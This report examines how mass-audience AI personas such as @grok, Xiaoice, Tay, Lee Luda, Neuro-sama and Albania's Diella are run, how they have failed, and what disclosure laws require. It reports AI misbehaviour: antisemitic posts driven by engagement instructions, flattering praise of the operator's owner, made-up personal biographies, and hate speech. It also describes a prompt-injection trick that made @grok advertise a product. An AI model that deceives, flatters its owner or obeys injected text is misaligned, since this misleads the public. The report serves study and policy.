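# Norms for an AI persona that speaks to a mass public audience

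## What a mass-audience AI persona is and how people use one

A mass-audience AI persona is the stable name, voice and character under which an AI system addresses the public. Some personas answer questions in open threads on social networks. Others stream video games, model clothes, read the news or speak for a ministry. The best documented is Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, which has answered users on the social network X from its own account, @grok, since March 2025. Anyone on X can put "@grok" in a post and ask for a joke, a translation or a judgment on who is right, and the answer appears publicly in the thread. In the last week of August 2025, users did this more than seven million times. People cannot check that many answers before they are posted, so whoever runs such an account has to decide in advance how it will treat elections, products, breaking news and lonely fans.

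### Who controls the words

Audiences interact only with the persona, but a trained program called a *model* generates its text. The *operator* is the company, agency, government or person that runs the persona and can change what it says. The quickest way to do this is to edit the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user speaks to it. The persona reaches its audience on a *platform*, which has its own rules and may or may not belong to the operator.

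*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reprints a short exchange with all of these parts. A user asked @grok whom it would choose among Bola Tinubu, Peter Obi and Atiku Abubakar "if you were a Nigerian voter", going strictly by competence, capacity and credibility. Grok gave Obi "a narrow edge" for his cleaner record. Another user then wrote that anyone who couldn't appreciate this was an enemy of the nation.

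The persona here is Grok, which the first user addressed as if it could vote. Whichever model xAI had connected to the account that day wrote the reply. xAI was the operator, and its system prompt shaped the reply, though nobody in the thread could see it. The platform was X, which xAI had bought in 2025, so the operator and the platform had the same owner. Probably nobody at xAI picked Obi, but xAI had decided, by giving an instruction or by not giving one, that the account would answer this kind of question with a name. A rule for a persona is a deliberate decision of this kind.

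Outsiders can also influence what @grok says, because it searches X for material before it replies. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer posted a nonsense word and an instruction in ornamental lettering. Anyone who then gave Grok the nonsense word got back a haiku praising a product called Glif. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who recorded the trick on his blog, called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this type of attack.

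### The forms a persona takes

Two questions sort the forms fairly well: who starts the exchange, and who gets to hear the answer.

A *public reply account*, such as @grok, answers users who tag it in open threads, where bystanders also read the answers. The Chinese social network Weibo runs a variant called Comment Robert, which chooses users' posts and comments to reply to uninvited. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Comment Robert had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025. The paper gives the example of a user who hoped to win concert tickets in a lottery. Comment Robert replied with a wish that every city on the user's music map be "sold out".

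A *livestreamed character* performs on video for a crowd and responds to messages from the chat. Neuro-sama, an AI-driven VTuber (a streamer who appears as an animated figure), is a well-known case. The questionnaire in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) asked viewers whether they could sometimes predict how "she" would react to a question. Whether people can predict a chatbot's reactions is a decent practical test of whether it has a persona or just a name.

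A *virtual influencer* is a synthetic figure who posts pictures and captions to followers, and its AI may do less than people suppose. Aitana López appears online as a 25-year-old gamer and fitness enthusiast from Barcelona and reportedly earns up to €10,000 a month. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera (2025) explain in *The Influence Evolution* that staff at her agency, The Clueless, design and manage everything she does. They judged in May 2025 that no influencer yet ran entirely on AI. A *presenter or official spokesperson* follows a script even more closely. The Ukrainian foreign ministry introduced one, Victoria Shi, in 2024 to deliver consular statements that officials write. Rules for these two forms apply mostly to the staff, while rules for a reply account have to work on the model itself because no staff stand between it and the public.

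The remaining form is the *character that chats privately with each of many fans*. Meta's AI Studio, launched in July 2024, lets creators build a bot that answers their followers in the creator's style, with replies labeled as AI. xAI has Ani, a romantic anime character. The character has the same name and personality for every fan, but each fan talks to it in a separate conversation with no bystanders.

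One operator can run several personas at once, so a rule written for "Grok" has to specify which Grok it covers. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* found, besides Ani, a doctor, a therapist and a companion prompted to have "wild conspiracy theories about anything and everything". xAI's public code page shows separate prompts for its Grok chat assistant and the @grok account. In October 2026, X's "Grok bots" gained the ability to search posts and brand mentions for marketers (Hutchinson 2026, *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*).

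### What changes when the answers are public

A private assistant answers one person who has asked for a response. A public persona differs in three ways, the first of which is partly a matter of scale.

**The same bias or error reaches everyone at once.** In early July 2025, @grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI later traced the behaviour to a few lines of instructions, which Willison reproduces. One line described the model as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another was an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led the model to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. The instructions applied wherever anyone tagged the account. Willison found that the "politically correct" line was in none of the published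 prompts, so reading them would not have warned outsiders.

How much the prompt was to blame is debatable. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the system prompt does not push other companies' models into racism. If he is right, much of the blame lies with the model. The distinction makes little difference to the audience, since the operator chose both the prompt and the model.

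A private assistant with hundreds of millions of users has the same weakness, since one bad edit reaches all of them. Only the public persona has the feedback loop, in which the model reads the thread before it replies, its reply becomes part of the thread, and the next reply builds on both. But a public failure is hard to miss, while a slant of the same size in private chats could go unnoticed for a long time because users don't see each other's answers.

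**People who didn't ask the question also read the answer.** Some of them are children, since X accepts users from the age of 13 in most countries. In a private chat, the model can fit its answer to one person, who chose the subject. In a public thread, the same answer goes to the asker, the person under discussion and anyone scrolling past.

Migliarini and colleagues reprint a case in which a user, under a post mourning the deaths from heavy rain in Nepal, told @grok to translate the message into English with curse words, in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and it did. In a private chat between friends this would be a tasteless joke, but here it was shown to people who had come to read a condolence message. Such cases were rare in their data. Software that screens for toxic language flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, and none as a threat or an attack on someone's identity. The true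 rate may be higher, because X could have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them. Two patterns stood out when they read the flagged replies. Users had told the model to play a character, or it had copied the tone of a user who was swearing at it. An instruction to match the user's tone may be harmless in a private assistant, but in a public reply account it gives the most abusive person in the thread some control over what everyone else reads.

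Even the person Comment Robert replies to is a bystander, because they posted about their own life and didn't ask anyone for a comment.

**The persona's answers become a record that others quote and argue over.** People who received Robert's replies founded a "Robert Victims Alliance" to share screenshots of its remarks, and the group has over 390,000 members. In *Grok in the Wild*, a study from the 2026 International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues observed that people arguing on X sometimes quote an old Grok post instead of asking again. Journalists quote Grok too. In November 2026, Landymore based a news story, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, on a Grok answer that criticized xAI's founder.

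The record of what a persona has said can also affect its later answers. A week after the July incident, xAI explained that when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, the model, which had none, searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme about itself. xAI had to instruct the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

A persona's posts are less durable than quotations of them. Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of Grok's replies after 48 hours, and in most of the missing cases they checked, the user's own post was gone too. Screenshots remain after a post is deleted, so an operator who deletes or corrects a reply may not have changed the version people are arguing about.

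### What people ask @grok for

Three research teams have sampled @grok's public activity on a large scale. The third is Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*. The three teams' samples differ enough that readers need to see the numbers side by side.

| | Bobek and colleagues | Migliarini and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period (2025) | 7 March to 28 May | March to early October | 15 August to 17 November |
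| Sample | 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply | 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads | 41,735 interactions, plus counts for all of X |
| Languages | All | All, mostly English | English, with counts for other languages |
| Views per Grok reply | Median 44 | Not reported | Median 20, mean 147 |
| Likes per Grok reply | Median 0 | Mean 38.8 | Median 0, mean 0.78 |

The last row stands out because Grok replies in GrokSet, Migliarini and colleagues' collection, have on average about fifty times as many likes as those in Mei and colleagues' sample. This is probably because GrokSet leans heavily towards busy threads, and its creators warn that their method may favour high-activity or controversial topics. GrokSet is useful for studying what happens when @grok enters a big public quarrel, but the other two are better guides to the typical reply.

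The sources report similar figures for politics. Bobek and colleagues used a language model to label each pair by topic, allowing several labels per pair, and it labeled 38.0% as politics and 35.5% as entertainment. Mei and colleagues used a different method, covered later months, and found that 37% of conversations were on political topics. Most requests are responses to something another person has posted. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 79.8% of the prompts were replies inside an existing thread.

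Migliarini and colleagues conclude that users often call on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" of polarised debates. They base this on GrokSet's largest topics, which include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, Turkish-Kurdish relations and vaccine safety, and on a reading of individual threads. They don't count how often it happens, but Mei and colleagues sorted every interaction in their sample into one of ten roles. Plain information-seeking, which they call the Oracle role, was the most common at 34.6%. Users wanted Grok to settle a disputed truth in 11.2% of interactions and to back their own side in 19.4%. In another 12.2%, they argued with Grok itself. One user repeatedly asked for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists in a public argument.

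The exact shares are uncertain because a model did the sorting, and the researchers found it hard to tell a neutral question from an attempt to get support for an argument. The ranking is still useful to anyone drafting a rule, because a user looking for backing will word the question to get it. The question may open with "isn't it the case that", and the user then uses the posted reply against a third person.

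This differs from how people use private assistants, where advice is among the most common requests. Mei and colleagues assigned just 0.6% of interactions to an Advisor role, but that probably overstates the difference, since their other classification, which allowed overlapping labels, found that 12.8% involved a request for an opinion or advice. They also saw little of the flattery, emotional dependence and private disclosure that researchers worry about in one-to-one chatbots, which is roughly what one would expect when strangers can read the conversation.

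Few people seem to tag Grok habitually. In Bobek and colleagues' random sample of replies, 76.8% of users tagged Grok once and only 1.46% tagged it five times or more. But someone who tagged Grok twenty times that spring could easily appear in the sample only once, so the true share of one-time users must be lower. Debates made up 18.6% of prompts from users who appeared more than once, compared with 10.3% from users who appeared once.

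### Huge volume, small audiences

Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts prompting @grok in the last seven days of August 2025. That week was unusual because use jumped on 27 August, the day the Grok account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views. Their hourly average over the full three months works out to about 3.9 million prompts a week, which better reflects ordinary use. About 62% of prompts got a reply. A persona's rules should also cover the 38% that got no reply, since users who have publicly demanded a verdict may infer something from not getting one.

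Few people see most of Grok's replies. Half had 20 views or fewer after two days, and 75.2% had no likes. The posts that opened the same threads had a median of 39,304 views. Timing accounts for part of the gap, because users called on Grok a median of 7.8 hours after a thread began, when most readers had moved on.

Even against other replies in the same thread, Grok's do worse. Migliarini and colleagues left out the opening posts and fitted a statistical model that compares authors within each thread:

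log(count + 1) = β₀ + β₁ · (author is Grok) + thread effect + error

The thread effect accounts for the whole conversation's popularity, so β₁ measures the difference between Grok and the humans in the same thread. For likes, β₁ is −0.087, reported as 8.3% fewer likes because e^−0.087 is about 0.917. For replies, it is −0.470, or 37.5% fewer. These percentages apply to the count plus one, which matters because so many counts are zero. People rarely reply to @grok, but they seem to quote it at least as readily as they quote humans. Users quoted Grok's posts an average of 0.68 times and human posts 0.55 times. This gap is small but slightly more than the margin of error, and it compares plain averages rather than posts within the same thread.

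Migliarini and colleagues suggest that the neutral tone and the lack of a social identity discourage people from replying. The reason may just as well be that people have nothing to add once an answer settles the question. In any case, the effect doesn't hold for AI speakers in general. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which discussions became substantially more responsive once AI participants joined, and people who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again. The AI in that experiment took part as a member of the group, whereas people on X mostly summon it to look things up.

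Even if each reply has a small audience, the total number of views is large. Mei and colleagues' averages of 8,499 English-language replies an hour and 147 views per reply imply about 200,000 replies and 30 million views a day in English alone. These totals are rough, but probably the right order of magnitude. The views are very unevenly spread. If half of all replies have 20 views or fewer, that half accounts for at most 7% of the total.

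An account like this probably influences people in two ways. Any slant in its standing instructions reaches readers in small doses through hundreds of thousands of replies a day, none of which would merit attention on its own. A small share of replies also reach a much larger audience, because they land in a busy thread or are quoted, screenshotted or reported in a headline. An operator will miss the slant by studying only the scandals, and will find almost none of the widely seen replies in a random sample. All of this concerns exposure, since none of the three teams measured whether anyone changed their mind.

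The figures are also from 2025, and they don't all describe the same product. Between March and November of that year, xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, rewrote the prompts after the July incident and, in August, opened @grok to every user of X, with tighter limits for those who don't pay. By March 2026, X had about 550 million users and Grok about 117 million a month, according to a SpaceX filing that Social Media Today summarised. The Grok number covers all users of the chatbot, not just those who tag it in public. Heavier use since the figures were collected would raise the totals, but whether the typical reply still reaches twenty people depends on how X now ranks and displays replies, which the company that writes the prompt also controls.

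## Choosing the persona's role: deployments in several countries compared

An operator's first decision is what job the persona has, because the job largely determines what people will ask it. Microsoft designed the chatbot Xiaoice as a friend, and because people talk to friends about anything, users raised the subject of whether Taiwan is part of China. Xiaoice therefore needed a rule on Taiwan. The synthetic presenter that reads crop prices on Indian television didn't need one, because viewers don't ask it about Taiwan and it couldn't answer if they did.

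The table compares ten deployments. Most are included because they drew press coverage, and the press prefers failures, so they are better evidence of how personas go wrong than of how often they do. The audience figures also measure different things. Microsoft's 660 million "active users" of Xiaoice, for example, were people who had subscribed to it.

| Persona, operator, country and launch | Audience | What it could discuss | What went wrong | What the operator changed | Latest position |
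|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice (Microsoft, China, 2014) | 660 million subscribers in five countries by July 2018 | Almost anything, as a friend | Tencent took it off the messaging service QQ after political remarks | The version on WeChat dodged political questions | Separate company since 2020 |
| Tay (Microsoft, US, 2016) | Young Americans on Twitter | Almost anything, in public | Racist and antisemitic posts within a day | Took it offline | Never relaunched |
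| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab, South Korea, 2020) | About 750,000 users in three weeks | Almost anything, as a friend | Hateful replies; misuse of private messages | New source of replies; detection of abusive users | Relaunched October 2022 |
| Neuro-sama (Vedal, UK, 2022) | About 1 million followers on Twitch, 1.1 million on Bilibili | Games, songs and whatever viewers raise | Two-week Twitch ban in January 2023 | Filters, training data, chat moderation | Streaming, with a concert due on 19 December 2026 |
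| AI characters (Meta, US, 2023) | Facebook and Instagram users | Each character's theme, plus open chat | Invented identities; users couldn't block them | Deleted the accounts | Gone since January 2025 |
| N3on's AI double (N3on, US, 2026) | His viewers on Kick | Whatever happened on stream | Backlash from viewers | Promised fixes | On trial in September 2026 |
| Diella (Albanian government, 2025) | Users of the state's online portal, then the whole country | Public services, then also public contracts | Investigation of the agency that built it | No change known | Still in use in September 2026 |
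| Victoria Shi (foreign ministry, Ukraine, 2024) | Ukrainians abroad and the press | Consular statements | No major failure known | Links to the official text from the start | Launched May 2024 |
| AI Krish and AI Bhoomi (DD Kisan, India, 2024) | Farmers | Weather, prices, farm policy | No major failure known | No change known | Launched May 2024 |
| El Pana and La Chama (Connectas, Venezuela, 2024) | Venezuelans online | Reports from partner newsrooms | No major failure known | No change known | Launched August 2024 |

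### Xiaoice and Tay

Xiaoice's developers wanted people to form long-term emotional connections with it. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft chose the character for the messaging app WeChat. The team collected the conversations of millions of people and marked each person as a desirable model or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made improper requests. Most of the desirable ones were young women, so the team made Xiaoice an affectionate 18-year-old girl. This explains Xiaoice's manners, but Caixin Global (2020) remarked that nobody had ever explained why a virtual teenager should be giving adults romantic advice.

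The developers measured success by *conversation-turns per session*, or CPS:

CPS = total conversation turns / number of sessions

The team averaged this score over one to six months so that tricks to prolong a single conversation wouldn't raise it. A bot can stretch today's conversation by repeatedly asking "what do you mean?", but people tire of it and don't come back, which lowers the score in the end. The first version scored 5 and the sixth, in July 2018, scored 23, while conversations between humans scored 9 in the team's own user study.

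That addresses the problem of boring users into talking, but not the problem of users who can't stop, because an average can't reveal them. Nine sessions of one turn and one session of 221 turns also give a CPS of 23. One Chinese user kept a conversation going for more than 29 hours and 7,151 turns. Zhou and colleagues wrote that users might become addicted, and the team made each session time out after 30 minutes to force a short break, even though this worked against its own measure of success.

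The pursuit of engagement also affected what Xiaoice said. To train the part that comments on photos, the developers rated many of the sample comments by how often users had followed up on them. Given a picture of someone pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, Xiaoice offered to help hold it and didn't name the tower. Rewarding engagement is fine for a persona that acts as a friend but wrong for one that people use to check facts. xAI blamed an instruction to be engaging for part of @grok's antisemitic behavior in July 2025.

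Microsoft then tried the idea in the United States. According to Fortune (2016), the company wanted to know whether a similar bot would be as captivating in a very different culture. Tay launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the manner of a teenage girl and answered users in public. Within a day, users had got it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, sometimes by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took Tay down and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It promised to bring the bot back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent, but never relaunched it.

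Xiaoice, with about 40 million users by then, had not gone the same way. Fortune credited Chinese censorship, since Xiaoice had learned from a heavily policed internet where the authorities would probably have shut down abusive users. Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, quoted on a Santa Clara University ethics blog, made a similar point, stressing how different the two settings were. The way Microsoft built Xiaoice may matter as much. Zhou and colleagues report that the team cleaned the databases from which Xiaoice drew its replies and wrote stock answers to replace offensive ones. Privacy is a weaker explanation, because users had published more than six million of their sessions with Xiaoice by August 2015. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

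Censorship didn't keep Xiaoice out of trouble for long. In August 2017 Tencent, acting as the platform rather than the operator, removed it from QQ, which had more than 800 million users according to Liu's *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*. The QQ version, called XiaoBing, had told users that its dream was to go to America. Tencent also removed BabyQ, a bot from the Chinese firm Turing Robot, which had answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. These remarks are known from screenshots, and Reuters could not verify a harsher one (*Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*, 2017). Tencent did confirm that it had taken both bots down.

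Reuters also tried the version of Xiaoice that was still running on WeChat. When asked about Chinese politics, it said it was "too young to understand". To a question about Taiwan it replied, "What are your dark intentions?" When the reporters asked for China's population, it gave no number and declared its deep love for the nation. The population reply looks like the result of a filter that reacted to the word "China", even though the question was a simple factual one. The Taiwan reply is worse. A refusal in the persona's own voice can easily be ruder than a plain one, and this one avoided the subject by accusing the person who asked.

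Microsoft gave two personas nearly the same job, and each broke the taboos of the country it was in. A list of dangerous subjects drawn up for one market will miss some that are dangerous in another. Microsoft did draw general lessons, however. It published ten guidelines for bots in 2018, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) traces some of them to problems with earlier chatbots.

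### Lee Luda and Meta's invented people

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, with the persona of a cheerful 20-year-old student. About 750,000 people talked to it in three weeks. It told some of them that it hated lesbians, and it made hostile remarks about Black people and disabled people. Other users noticed that its replies contained what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

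Both problems came from the messages Luda drew on. It picked its replies from about 100 million sentences that young women had sent to people they knew on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app. Scatter Lab had the messages because couples had submitted them to another of its products, Science of Love, which estimated how much affection a chat showed. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. Science of Love's terms mentioned the development of new services, but the commission decided that this didn't amount to consent to build a chatbot.

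People had therefore written all of Luda's replies, but not for Luda to use. "I really can't stand them" is harmless in a text about noisy neighbours, but it is hate speech as an answer to a question about lesbians. Checking the stored sentences one by one would miss this, because the offence arises only when the software matches a reply to a question.

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022 on its own app, Nutty. The company kept the persona's name and its role as a friend, but a model now composed the replies instead of copying real messages. It also added software to detect abusive users and warn or block them. A persona that fails in a role may only need a different way of producing its replies, although a friend who will talk about anything is still one of the hardest roles to write rules for.

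The biographies Meta gave its AI characters were a problem. The company introduced 28 characters in September 2023, some with the faces of celebrities, and dropped the celebrity versions the next year. A few of the others kept their profiles on Facebook and Instagram, but the public had largely forgotten them. People went looking for the old profiles and found them after a Meta executive told the *Financial Times*, in the last days of 2024, about plans for AI accounts with biographies and profile pictures.

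*Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) describes conversations with two of Meta's AI personas. Karen Attiah, a *Washington Post* columnist, questioned an account that described itself as a "Black queer momma". It told her that its creators included no Black people, and it had told a white friend of hers that it was Italian American. Another account, "Grandpa Brian", claimed to be a retired Black entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. It told a CNN journalist that it was based partly on a real man, but later admitted that its whole biography was fiction.

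The coverage gave such answers too much credit by treating them as confessions, since a chatbot generally doesn't know who built it and these two followed the lead of whoever was asking. Meta never confirmed the chatbots' account of its staff. But the design made the questions inevitable. If a persona claims an ethnicity and a childhood, people will ask about them, and it can only make up more or admit that none of it is true. A designer can give a character tastes, jokes and a way of talking without giving it a birthplace or making it a member of a group that real people belong to.

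Meta said it removed the accounts because a bug had stopped users from blocking them. An operator should probably check that blocking works before launch, since it is the one control that every member of the audience has.

### Livestreamers

Neuro-sama is the longest-running success in the table apart from Xiaoice, and it is run by one person, a pseudonymous British programmer called Vedal. He first built it in 2018 to play the rhythm game *osu!*, and gave it a voice, an animated figure and a language model in December 2022. On 28 December it denied the Holocaust on stream, and on 11 January 2023 Twitch banned the channel for two weeks for "hateful conduct". Vedal said Twitch hadn't told him which remark led to the ban, but most observers assumed it was the Holocaust denial. He thought the offensive comments came from the model trying to be witty with the chat.

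Before the ban, he had already begun to tighten the filter on what Neuro-sama could say, select its training data by hand and have the viewers' chat moderated. Tay's designers also had to worry about what users would feed it, but on a stream someone can remove a message before the model answers it.

When the model produces something forbidden, the present filter replaces it with the word "filtered". Viewers can therefore tell that something has been held back, which a smooth change of subject like BabyQ's would hide. The filter also suits the show. In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, more than 90% of the viewers surveyed found Neuro-sama less predictable than human streamers who use animated figures, and about as many valued the chaos. The respondents were mostly keen fans, but making this persona reliably bland would remove what they enjoy about it.

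Vedal often appears beside Neuro-sama as a small turtle, arguing with it and sometimes debugging it live. Early streams mostly showed Neuro-sama alone, and viewers pushed for more of him. He also cut the streams from nine hours to two or three, partly to avoid boring viewers. The channel had almost 100,000 followers when Twitch banned it and has about a million now. In January 2026 it became the third most-subscribed channel in Twitch's history. The ban evidently did no lasting harm to the business, so an operator of such a persona can't count on platform penalties to keep its standards up.

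A deployment from September 2026 took the opposite approach on nearly every point. N3on, a 22-year-old American who streams on the platform Kick, announced an AI version of himself that would run nonstop while he slept. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which N3on called himself the "first AI streamer in the world" and named GPT-6 Astra as the model. X users attached a correction that Neuro-sama had been streaming since 2022. Viewers called him a sellout. On his next stream he replied, "First off, it's not AI", contradicting his own post, and added that people were working on fixes.

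In the announcement, he told viewers before going to bed, "Don't make me do anything that can jail me." He evidently expected the audience to steer the double, and he knew that its behaviour would count as his. When a fictional character says something vile, it embarrasses its operator, but a double's words are attributed to the real person, who in this case was asleep.

Copies of real people are also easy to forge. Grayson (2026), in *Man Sentenced To Almost Four Years In Prison For Using AI*, reports that a Florida man received 47 months for posing as N3on online. He had sent the organisers of a cryptocurrency project an AI-generated voice recording to confirm that N3on was taking part, and they paid him about $260,000. Nothing connects the fraud to the AI stream. But once a streamer has an authorised synthetic voice, people can no longer identify a fake message by its artificial sound,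 so the operator needs to give them another way to check.

### Spokespeople, newsreaders and a minister

Victoria Shi, the AI spokesperson for Ukraine's foreign ministry, reads officials' statements. AI generates its figure and voice but does not make policy. Its face is modeled on the singer Rosalie Nombre, with her consent. From the start, the ministry has guarded against forgeries by putting a QR code on each video that links to the written statement on its website, so a viewer who doubts a clip can compare the two.

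AI news presenters mostly work the same way. DD Kisan, the Indian state broadcaster's channel for farmers, introduced AI Krish and AI Bhoomi in May 2024 to read weather, market prices and news of government schemes, and advertised that they could speak 50 languages. The private Indian channel Aaj Tak had put an AI presenter called Sana on air the year before. AI presenters appeal to broadcasters because they can fill airtime cheaply and in many languages. Broadcasters need the same rules they already have for human newsreaders, plus a requirement that someone check the translations, since editors can't catch mistakes in languages they don't speak.

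After Venezuela's disputed presidential election of July 2024, the government arrested journalists, and reporters feared being identified. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, gathered reports from about twenty newsrooms and had two synthetic presenters, El Pana and La Chama ("the buddy" and "the girl"), read them so that no reporter had to show their face. Hiding who wrote the material would be a fault in most personas, but it was the purpose of these two, and the audience could still hold Connectas responsible because it put its name to the project.

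A script doesn't guarantee good judgment. In October 2024, OFF Radio Kraków, a Polish public station that had recently let its presenters go, relaunched with three AI hosts. One of them "interviewed" the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012. The station ended the experiment after about a week of protest. People objected to the job the station had given the AI and to the decision to simulate a dead woman's speech. Staff had made both choices, and no model had malfunctioned.

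Albania changed the role of its AI persona, Diella, within a year of launching it. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people find services and documents. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister and the task of keeping corruption out of public contracts. A week later, Diella addressed parliament by video while opposition members protested.

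As an assistant, the persona had to explain how to get a birth certificate. Now that it is called a minister, people can ask it whether a particular contract was fair, whether the opposition has a point, or whether a colleague takes bribes. The new title, rather than any change in the software, opened it to these political questions, some of which are about named people.

Diella completed its first year in the post while the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged tender rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern the agency and don't show that Diella did anything wrong. But they make its role as the public face of the fight against corruption untenable, because an agency suspected of corruption helped to build it. Careful wording can't fix this, so the persona needs a different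 operator or a different job.

In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape official decisions. Formally, it is Rama, because the decree that appointed his cabinet made him responsible for Diella's creation and operation. He has not backed away from that responsibility. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. A portal assistant is suited to making services more accessible, but to hold the state accountable, citizens need someone they can question and remove, and that person is still Rama.

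### The designer's choices

The difference between scripted and generated speech is whether a responsible person read the words before the audience did. By this test, Victoria Shi's speech is scripted, but the first Lee Luda's was generated, although humans had written all its sentences. For scripted speech, the operator can use ordinary editorial rules about who signs off a text and who corrects it. Generated speech requires instructions and filters for the model, tests of how the model behaves under pressure, and a person who can stop it. The cases support using scripts when the persona speaks for a state or a newsroom. An official statement is worth little if the office didn't decide to make it, and the ministry loses nothing by having Shi say only what officials wrote.

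Some personas deliver scripts and also generate their own answers, and each role needs its own rules. A persona presented as a minister, for example, can give a scripted speech to parliament and generate answers on a website. Most of the audience won't know which statements were scripted and which were generated.

A persona can keep to a narrow subject more easily if its role gives people no reason to raise others. People open a government portal to get a document, but they open a chat with an 18-year-old friend to talk, and Microsoft's attempt to block politics afterwards produced the non-answer about China's population. It is better to choose a role that fits the subjects the operator can handle than to choose a friend or a know-it-all and then write a list of exceptions. The friend role may also be losing ground commercially in China, where Alibaba and ByteDance have withdrawn human-like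 bots, according to a 2026 news item, *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. The operator should review the list of likely questions whenever the persona gets a new title or task, because even a new title can change that list immediately, as it did for Albania's government.

Whether the persona replies at all matters more for safety than anything else in the table. Tay, Luda and Neuro-sama all made their worst remarks in exchanges with users, whereas the presenters and Victoria Shi didn't reply to users and so couldn't be provoked by them. That is close to true by definition. But a broadcast-only persona can't clear up a misunderstanding, and replies are the main thing an entertainer offers. A persona can also answer only messages that a moderator has approved, as a radio host takes screened calls. This suits a stream or a weekly question session, but @grok posts too many replies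 for it to work.

Volume also limits what a human co-host can do. Vedal can hear what Neuro-sama says and contradict it on the spot because it mostly says one thing at a time to everyone. No one could do that for a persona in a million separate chats. The evidence for co-hosts is also limited. It comes mainly from one channel, whose host is unusually good at the role and also changed his filters, training data and moderation. Still, a co-host takes little extra effort on a single stream, and N3on tried the alternative, leaving a copy of himself alone with the audience all night. An operator with nobody to cover the night can stream for fewer hours.

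## Disclosing that the persona is an AI and who controls it

The audience of any AI persona may need to know that the speaker is an AI, who operates it, and what instructions it follows. Most laws and platform labels deal only with the first.

Knowing that the speaker is an AI helps people discount claims that only a human could honestly make. Nobody who knows that Meta's "Grandpa Brian" is software will believe that he grew up in Harlem. To spot a conflict of interest, people also need to know who operates the persona. In November 2025, around the time of an update to Grok, users found that it praised Elon Musk lavishly and ranked him as "the world's top human". Readers who know that Musk's company runs Grok are less likely to take this for the opinion of a neutral machine than those who know only that it is an AI. People who can read the persona's instructions can learn something more specific,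 such as whether the operator has told it to ignore a source or favour a view.

An AI label matters most to people who come across a reply later, in a busy thread, a quotation or a screenshot, because the person who typed "@grok" already knows what they are talking to. The word "AI" or "bot" therefore has to appear in the reply itself or in the name above it. A designer can test this by cropping a reply to the size of a typical screenshot and checking whether a stranger could still tell that it came from an AI. The operator's name can go on the profile, as long as the persona repeats it in any answer about the operator, its owner or its competitors. The persona's instructions are too long for the reply or the profile and need a linked page.

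### What the law requires

| | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | China: labelling measures | California: bot disclosure law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 1 July 2019 |
| Who is bound | Those who supply AI systems and those who use them professionally | Services that generate content, platforms that spread it, users who post it | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive Californians for a sale or a vote |
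| What people must see | A notice when they interact with an AI; labels on deep fakes and on some published text | A visible label on or around the content | A clear and conspicuous statement that the account is a bot |
| Obvious cases | Exempt, but very narrowly | No exemption | No exemption, but the law only covers attempts to mislead |
| Artistic cases | A less intrusive label | No exemption | No exemption, but the law only covers sales and votes |
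| Must the audience see the operator's name? | Only in some cases | No, it goes in the file's metadata | No |

**The European Union.** Article 50 assigns duties to two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system or commissions one, and offers it under its own name. The *deployer* uses a system professionally and decides its purpose. xAI is Grok's provider and, on the most natural reading, also the deployer of the @grok account. An agency that makes a virtual influencer with another company's image generator is only a deployer. A hobbyist is exempt, but a streamer who regularly earns money from the persona is not. Companies outside the EU are covered if they direct their output there. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat posting a deep fake on the open internet as directing it to the EU.

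The provider must design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The Commission lists social network bots and AI companions among the systems covered. The rule applies even when the AI starts the exchange, so it would cover an uninvited commenter like Weibo's Comment Robert. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where users may become attached to the system, and a new disclosure whenever someone asks what the system is or seems confused. The Commission says that a line in the terms of service, an invisible watermark, the word "assistant", or a statement that the system "uses LLMs" is not enough on its own.

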